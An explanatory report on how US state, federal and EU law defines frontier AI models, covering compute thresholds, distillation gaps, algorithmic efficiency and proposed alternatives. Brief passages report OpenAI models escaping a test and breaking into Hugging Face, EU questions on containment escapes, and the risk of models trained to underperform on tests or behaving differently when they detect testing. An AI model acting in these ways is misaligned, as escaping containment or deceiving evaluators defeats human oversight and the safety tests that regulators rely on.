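New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Like SB 1047, its definition combined a 10^26 threshold with a floor of $100 million in computing costs, but it also covered models made by distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, often using the larger model's answers as training data. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost.

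In March 2026 the legislature replaced this definition with California's wording. This removed the cost floor, which broadened the definition, and the clause on distilled models, which narrowed it. The loss of the distillation clause may matter more, because SB 53's list of what counts as compute does not clearly include the operations used to train the larger model from which a model is distilled. A company could use 5 × 10^26 operations to train a model for internal use, then distil it with 10^25 operations and sell the result. The large model would count as a frontier model, but the distilled model sold to the public might not.

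Illinois followed with SB 315, which also matches California's wording. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three states' measures as enacted laws.

| Text | Compute test | Cost or revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | More than 10^26, or enough to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | None |
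| SB 1047, final version | More than 10^26 | More than $100 million in training costs |
| SB 53, 2025 | More than 10^26, including later training | Extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | More than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | More than $100 million in computing costs |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | California's wording | California's wording |
| Illinois SB 315 | California's wording | California's wording |

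Unlike the European laws on nanomaterials, the three state laws share one definition, so a developer has to check it only once. But any error in the threshold would apply in all three states. New York and Illinois also wrote the number into their statutes, so correcting it there would normally take a vote in each legislature.

A federal law could replace this arrangement. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argued that only the federal government can guarantee a single up-to-date standard. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would adopt California's definition. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also put forward the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In October 2026 both were still proposals.

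A third federal text, a draft bill written by Anthropic, leaked that month. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the company had been offering it to members of Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing policy ideas into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

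The draft set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and equal to the one at which European law presumes systemic risk. David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His concern has some basis, because at the prices in the earlier example, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

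Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. The bill would reportedly have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

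Sacks and Hashim could both be right, because a law can cover many companies and require little of them. Hashim's objection would not have come up in a debate about the threshold alone.

### More models above the threshold

The first model above 10^26 was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, 16 months after the executive order. In May 2025, the research group Epoch AI projected that roughly 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Sexton gives the 2030 projection as 239. Kumar and Manning separately forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

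Epoch AI thinks its projections are probably too low in one respect, because as the threshold falls further behind the most advanced models, more of the models above it will be too obscure for anyone to document. It concluded that regulators would have to raise a compute threshold over time or deal with a large number of models.

The projections could also be too high. They assume that developers will keep training much larger models, and they rely partly on outside estimates of the compute used to train existing models. Those estimates have proved unreliable for at least one leading developer, Anthropic.

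A threshold can cover 200 models and still work as intended, because a dangerous model stays dangerous when others catch up with it. The argument for raising the threshold is that most of the 200 will probably be harmless, and that developers will have tested many similar models by then. The Center for Data Innovation described covering too many models as a "compliance tax" of risk frameworks, audits and reporting duties.

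SB 53 would place a light burden on most newcomers. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes only a high-level transparency report for developers that meet the compute threshold but not the revenue test. A company that can pay for 10^26 operations can afford to write one. The burden could be much heavier if a later law required licences or outside tests at the same threshold.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for this kind of restraint. It recommended using a compute threshold only to identify models that might be risky, so that regulators can require notification, testing and risk assessment. Further safeguards, it said, should depend on the results. A crude threshold does less harm when exceeding it leads to a closer look than when it leads directly to a restriction. Stamm had defended the European definition of a nanomaterial in much the same way.

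### The same capability for less compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on compute in this way:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how fast capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with F/e^(Δb/k) FLOP.

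To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They found enough data for three families of four models each, all made by Meta. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need this many three years later:

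10^26 / 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10^23

That is less than 0.5 per cent of the threshold. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, the training would cost about $640,000. The May 2024 text of SB 1047 would have covered such a model, but the final text would not have.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three families gave central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range was from 1 (no improvement) to 50. After three years, the compute needed could be anywhere between 10^26 and 8 × 10^20. Ho and colleagues also tried a second measure, which followed the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest capability, and found a ninefold yearly improvement, with a range of 3 to 40. At ninefold, the requirement after three years would be about 1.4 × 10^23, and even at threefold it would fall to 3.7 × 10^24.

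The calculation also assumes that new algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but they may save more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gave an example with invented numbers in which one technique makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements work like this, a rate measured on the largest models will overstate how much compute new algorithms save on small ones. The figure of 4.6 × 10^23 is therefore better treated as a rough illustration than as a forecast.

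The effect appears in actual models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the chips at $5.6 million and reported benchmark scores comparable with those of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models earlier that year.

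### Leading models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were below the threshold, having taken less than 10^26 operations to train. He did so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which mainly discussed other ways to measure progress, and Radar Digital reported the disclosure in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

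Kaplan's figure seems to use roughly the same measure as SB 53. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) pointed to in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Kaplan also wrote that many of the models had used considerably less than 10^26.

He did not say which models these were. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that they included Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and that the more powerful Mythos and Fable models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the guess is right, Claude Opus 4.7 is not a frontier model under California law, although Sexton had listed it in May as one of seven frontier models in the world.

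Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and Kaplan's "most" implies that at least one model exceeded the threshold. SB 53 applies to any company that "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit, so a company does not lose that status by switching to smaller models. But most of the law's duties concern particular models.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Effect for a model below 10^26 |
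|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing a model | All frontier developers | No report required |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | No report required |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The summaries can leave the model out |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Large frontier developers | The company still needs a framework, but it need not cover the model |
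| Protect employees who report catastrophic risks | All frontier developers | Still applies, but the risk has to involve a frontier model |

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the incident reports and internal-use summaries concern the developer's "frontier models", and the National Law Review says the same of the transparency reports. Even the duties that bind the whole company, such as the framework requirement, are largely about models above the threshold, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that a frontier model helps to cause.

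The practical loss is smaller than the table suggests. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its main models whether or not they exceed 10^26, and it would probably lose customers' trust if it stopped. The larger problem is that a developer that never exceeds the threshold would have no obligations under SB 53, however capable its models were, and there will be more such developers if efficiency keeps improving. The disclosure also makes Anthropic's choice of 10^25 in its October draft easier to understand. Anthropic knew how little compute its own models had taken, so it had good reason to think 10^26 was too high, though nothing public shows that this was why it chose the lower number.

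Lowering the threshold would not close every gap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The compute threshold was probably not the reason. The law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, except when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody could easily fall outside that definition, however large the model.

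According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI asked California that August to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. On 18 November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### The review due in January 2027

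The California Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. It must then report annually. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold in about 15 months, so annual reports are frequent enough to reveal the problem. It is much less certain that legislators would act on them that often.

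SB 53 also limits what the department is likely to recommend. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can check whether it applies. The first two favour compute over capability, since a developer can calculate training compute (6ND) in advance but cannot know how well a model will perform until it exists.

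Compute does worse on the third. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high. Outsiders relying on those estimates could have wrongly concluded that SB 53 covered some models, and they learned otherwise only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

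## The European Union's category of models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a lower compute threshold than California's, at 10^25 operations. A model above the threshold is only presumed to belong to the regulated class. Developers can argue against the presumption, and officials can add models that took less compute. The European Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, while California's legislature has to pass one to correct its own.

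### From general-purpose models to systemic risk

In its original proposal, the Commission proposed in 2021 to regulate AI systems according to the risks of their use. Parliament and the national governments added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other products. The definition excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

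Nobody can measure "significant generality" directly, so the European Commission suggested a proxy in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The consultation draft had used 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission explained that several models behind its earlier figure came from academic groups and non-profits, and it did not think those models represented what the act should cover.

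The 10^23 figure is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can be general-purpose.

Some general-purpose models also have "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities" that could significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the model or because it could harm health, safety, rights or society. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The British government defined frontier AI in similar words in October 2023 but did not say when the comparison should be made. The Commission compares a model with the best models available when the developer notifies the Commission, and it expects the required level to rise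 as capabilities increase.

Whether a model falls in the systemic-risk category therefore depends on its rank as well as its abilities, so a new model might not qualify even though an older one with the same abilities did.

Officials can't rank a model that doesn't exist yet, so the act again uses compute as a proxy. *Article 51* (European Commission, official text as of July 2026) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. One type of chip used in the guidelines has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. Training on 10,000 of these chips at half their peak speed would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

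The developer then has to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these duties apply even to models released under an open-source licence, which would exempt a model without systemic risk from some of the usual documentation requirements.

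### Two imaginary models

Suppose one company trains a chatbot called Mammoth with 3 × 10^25 operations, and it is much less capable than the best models. Another company trains a chatbot called Wren with only 5 × 10^24 operations, and it matches the best models. Both chatbots are plainly general-purpose.

The law presumes that Mammoth has high-impact capabilities. Its developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 operations. The developer will usually know this before training starts, because companies plan and reserve computing power in advance. Along with the notification, the developer can use actual or forecast test scores to argue that Mammoth is not among the most advanced models.

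The burden of proof is on the developer, and the European Commission takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold, so Mammoth's threefold excess would weaken the developer's case. Promising good safeguards would not help, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing a systemic risk, which the developer must do anyway, and not as evidence that the risk is absent. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and the guidelines set no deadline for its decision. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it says so. The developer would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially, for example if further training made Mammoth much better.

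Before training, the developer can only forecast how well Mammoth will perform, and the Commission compares that forecast with the best models available at that time. A model expected to match them would stay in the class even if rivals were well ahead by its release.

Wren was trained with too little compute for the presumption to apply, so its developer has no duty to notify anyone. But on a literal reading, Article 51 already covers Wren, because it includes any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute was used to train it. The developer would have to comply without a clear way of knowing that it should. The article requires capabilities to be judged using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", but the Commission's guidelines left those to later legislation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, the act's preamble also recognises that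 people may understand a model's capabilities better after its release.

Wren would probably enter the class by designation. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Either way, the Commission has to consider the criteria in the act's Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists these criteria, which start with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. Wren might look ordinary on all three, so the case for designating it would depend more on later criteria, such as its test results, autonomy and number of users. Its duties would begin when the Commission informed the developer, who could ask for a reassessment after six months.

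The Wren example is plausible. DeepSeek's V3 came close to being a real case. It took even less compute and roughly matched GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's most capable model by then.

The guidelines describe no comparable reassessment for a model that entered the class through the presumption when it was among the best and later fell behind. Such a model apparently stays in the class unless the threshold rises above its training compute. It keeps any dangerous abilities it had, which is a reason to leave it in the class, though this may seem unfair to its developer.

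### Which operations count

The same guidelines are more detailed than the American laws about which operations a developer has to add up.

| Developers must count | Developers can leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other step that adjusts the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discard | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
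| Training other models whose parameters they merge into this one | Training a larger model from which they distil this one |
| | Failed experiments and research that only taught their staff something |

Discarded data can make a large difference. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 operations. One trillion of those tokens came from the company's own 500-billion-parameter model, which wrote 10 trillion tokens, of which the company kept the best tenth. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the writing took

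2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 10^25

operations. The total is 1.6 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the company had to count only the tokens it kept, the total would be 7 × 10^24, and the presumption would not apply.

The exclusion for distillation has the opposite effect, and it explicitly creates a gap that California's wording may also leave. A company that distilled a large model into something like Wren would have to count the compute used to generate any private training data for Wren with the large model, but not the compute used to train the large model itself. The Commission gave no reason for the exclusion, which is hard to reconcile with its general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

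The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. Outsiders have little chance of catching larger errors. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Outsiders have made mistakes about the compute behind Claude, which supports the letter's demand.

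### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes the legal provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Mammoth, the threshold would be 10^25 operations. A company that used more to modify it would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk, because the presumption also applies to the modified model.

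If the company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Keeping Mammoth's compute secret therefore makes it easier for the developer's customers to become providers.

The Commission chose a relative limit because fine-tuning a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one. It admitted in 2025 that few modifications might reach the limit at that time. The rule spares thousands of small firms, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. Someone using a tiny fraction of the original compute can undo much of the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The Commission argued that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of modifications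 above the limit, which implies that the developer should plan for smaller ones.

The rule may also leave a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The first company never reached 10^25, and the second is not normally a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. Neither would have to notify the Commission unless officials departed from the one-third rule, which is only indicative.

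### What the Commission had done by late 2026

The duties began in August 2025, and since then the Commission has been able to rule on developers' arguments and designate models. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had enforcement powers, which allow it to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

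Before August 2026 the Commission's AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reported that the office expected to continue these discussions and to use its formal powers where they fell short. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. The office must therefore have had a working view of which companies had models in the class.

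In the autumn, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. Its guidelines require companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, apparently even if nobody is hurt. This is an advantage over California's law, which did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

There is less public evidence on designations. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, of 25 November 2026, mentions the first enforcement actions and the questions to the two companies, but no designation or qualified alert. It also gives no figures for notifications and reports no decisions on developers' arguments. These omissions are weak evidence that none of these things had happened, since the news item is short and the Commission has to protect companies' trade secrets. But the Commission appointed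 the panel only in June 2026, so the panel could not have issued an alert in the first ten months that the duties applied.

The compute threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026. In February, the Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year and given the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. EU legislators amended the AI Act that summer, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems, and did not change the threshold.

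### Is a power to update enough?

On paper, the Commission has more power than California officials, who can only recommend a change. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. But the Commission decides when it is necessary, and the article sets no deadline. In 2015, after Sweden sued, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had acted unlawfully by missing a 2013 deadline for criteria on hormone-disrupting chemicals. Without a deadline to point to, a government that wanted to force a change to the AI threshold would have a much harder case.

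It is less clear that leaving the threshold unchanged has done much harm. As more models exceed 10^25, the presumption will cover more models like Mammoth, whose developers must either accept the duties or argue that they should not apply. Officials in Brussels must review those arguments. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July that the EU's new enforcement team had 38 members. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the fixed threshold covers too many models, reviewing them could use up the time officials need to find the few it misses.

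Raising the threshold from 10^25 to the American 10^26 could easily make things worse. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it, so the Commission would have to establish their capabilities case by case. It is fair to call the current threshold outdated if that means it no longer identifies only the leading models, but a higher number wouldn't necessarily identify them better.

No compute threshold can classify both Mammoth and Wren correctly, because any threshold low enough to include Wren also includes Mammoth, which took six times as much compute. The Commission can correct each case separately, by accepting the provider's argument about Mammoth and designating Wren, but changing the 10^25 threshold would fix at most one of them. Article 51 also allows the Commission to add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, which matters more for such cases than the power to change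 the threshold. The February list is discouraging because the Commission put the review of the threshold ahead of the criteria for systemic risk.

### The cost to legal certainty

Changing the number takes time because the Commission has to consult experts and adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the national governments can block within three months, or six if either asks for longer. Parliament blocked a revised definition of nanomaterials in food this way in 2024. Half a year is a long delay for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but it also gives developers some warning.

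Raising the threshold would upset few developers, although some would have spent money on duties that no longer applied. Lowering it would be harder on them, because a company might plan a model at 9 × 10^24 operations to stay out of the class, then learn halfway through training that the threshold had fallen to 5 × 10^24. The Commission could avoid most of this by applying a lower threshold only to training runs that start after the change, but this would leave some capable models out of the class for a few more months.

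Developers already face more uncertainty than an occasional change of this sort would cause. The level of "the most advanced models" can rise whenever a rival releases a better model, and Mammoth's developer cannot predict when that will happen. New benchmarks would help the Commission recognise models like Wren, but they would give developers less certainty than a compute threshold does.

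## Proposals for a definition that keeps pace with the technology

A compute threshold can cover a large, mediocre model and miss a small, excellent one, and changing the number cannot fix that. Most proposals for reform therefore go further. Some would adjust the threshold automatically, while others would measure something other than compute or regulate companies instead of models.

| Proposal | Measure | Who measures | When a developer knows its status |
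|---|---|---|---|
| Relative compute threshold | Training compute compared with the largest run so far | The developer, but it also needs its rivals' figures | Before training, unless a rival's larger run moves the threshold |
| Capability test | Scores on selected tasks | A government body or outside testers | After at least part of the training |
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts unseen text | The developer, on an agreed text | Roughly before training, exactly after pretraining |
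| Company-based trigger | A company's yearly spending or total compute | The company and its auditors | Usually months in advance |
| Unfamiliarity | How far a model goes beyond those already studied | A regulator advised by experts | Probably only after talking to the regulator |

### Thresholds relative to the largest training run

A relative threshold covers every model trained with, say, at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date. Kumar and Manning compared this rule with fixed thresholds in their 2025 forecast. Their median estimates were that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. For the relative threshold, the median stayed at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

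The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the first two figures are running totals and the third counts one year's releases. Four years at that rate would produce about 60 models, not far below 81, unless the law stopped covering older models as larger ones appeared. The advantage should grow after 2028, since Kumar and Manning expect the number of models crossing the fixed thresholds each year to keep rising.

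To make the forecast, they first projected the total compute that companies would use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate averages the 6.3-fold yearly growth in past training compute with another analyst's estimate of 3.4-fold, which they weighted three times as heavily. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided that compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

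A little algebra shows why the relative count is so stable. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is roughly

n = f/(ms)

Here f is the fraction of training compute that goes to these models, s is the largest run's share of all training compute, and m is the average size of these models as a fraction of the largest. With f = 0.9, m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, n is 15. Total compute does not appear in the formula, so the count stays the same no matter how fast the industry grows, as long as the pattern holds.

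The forecast assumes that it will hold, so the stability partly reflects that assumption. If more companies could afford runs close in size to the largest and s fell to 0.1, the count would double to 30. Kumar and Manning let s vary between 5 and 50 per cent, which helps explain their wide 90 per cent range of 6 to 35 models. Their data came from a list of notable models, so they probably missed some obscure ones, and they did not try to count models that companies never release.

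A relative threshold works badly if the most capable models are not the largest. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, which raises the threshold to 2 × 10^26. The fixed threshold of 10^26 already excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and the relative one would exclude them by a wider margin that grows with each new record run. A relative threshold keeps the class from growing, but it does not help identify efficient models.

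Developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which companies usually keep secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish a new threshold once a year. Developers would then know before training whether the threshold would cover their model, but the regulator would need a way to verify the companies' figures.

### Testing for capability

*Legal Considerations* described compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warned that definitions with several layers of proxies easily stop serving their purpose. Testing capability directly removes one layer. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to assign the task of defining frontier AI to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Department of Commerce body that tests AI models. After consulting companies, it would write a definition based on the capabilities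 relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly.

The proposal is also meant to keep the category small, and the two aims can conflict. If the test is whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network, three models might pass in the first year and 60 in the third. If officials leave the pass mark alone, the category becomes twenty times as large. If they raise it until only three models pass, the category excludes 57 models that can still break into the network. Raising the mark makes sense if networks have become harder to attack, but not just because more models pass.

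A fixed capability test would not start to miss capable models as algorithms improve, which is the problem the equivalence clause in the first version of SB 1047 was meant to prevent. But the test can still become outdated as computing gets cheaper. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often do better with more compute per answer. A model might fail the network test on a budget of $10 and pass on a budget of $1,000. As prices fall, more people can afford the larger budget, so a model that was harmless in practice at its release may become dangerous without any change to the model or the test. Testers would have to revise the budget to keep up.

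Capability tests also come late. A developer can test unfinished versions of a model, but may have already trained something dangerous by the time the result is certain. Companies that want to avoid regulation could train a model to do badly on the test, or put little effort into their own testing. Even an honest company may get misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

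### The White House's classified threshold

The US government has adopted a capability test for one kind of risk. In an order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told officials to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the order sets no compute threshold.

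Under the voluntary framework the order called for, developers can ask during development whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Secrecy makes the test harder to game, since a developer cannot easily train a model to fail unseen questions. But it also means that the NSA could change the threshold without the public being able to compare the new version with the old one, and a developer would learn little beyond its own result. The definition is also narrow, because it would exclude a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking, although Biden's order covered both dangers.

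*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline and previewed it to selected technology companies. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy favoured the largest companies, because the previews had mostly excluded smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

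On 13 October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework had still not been released and that the models it covered were still unclear. Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If companies do feel unable to refuse a review, the secrecy is harder to defend, because smaller developers cannot plan for a requirement they have never seen. In September, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* on a separate voluntary accord between Trump and six AI companies, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

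### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the related measure that Pachocki named, is e^L. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens.

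Pachocki wanted companies to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expected new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to the passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. These limits would apply to development and would not be a legal definition, but legislators could use the same measurements to decide which models to regulate.

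Loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when developers use more chips, so unlike compute, it could identify a model that reached the frontier with few chips. Developers can also forecast it fairly well from smaller training runs.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second. A regulator who chose a loss threshold in 2025 could easily have misjudged by years when models would reach it.

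The regulator also would not have known what the number meant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Anthropic's Kaplan replied on 4 December with three objections, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarised. The first is that pretraining loss leaves out what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The report gave these figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from a general index of capability:

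| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A law covering models with a loss below 0.88 would have included GPT-4.5 but not o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. A definition based on loss would have reflected almost none of OpenAI's progress for most of that time.

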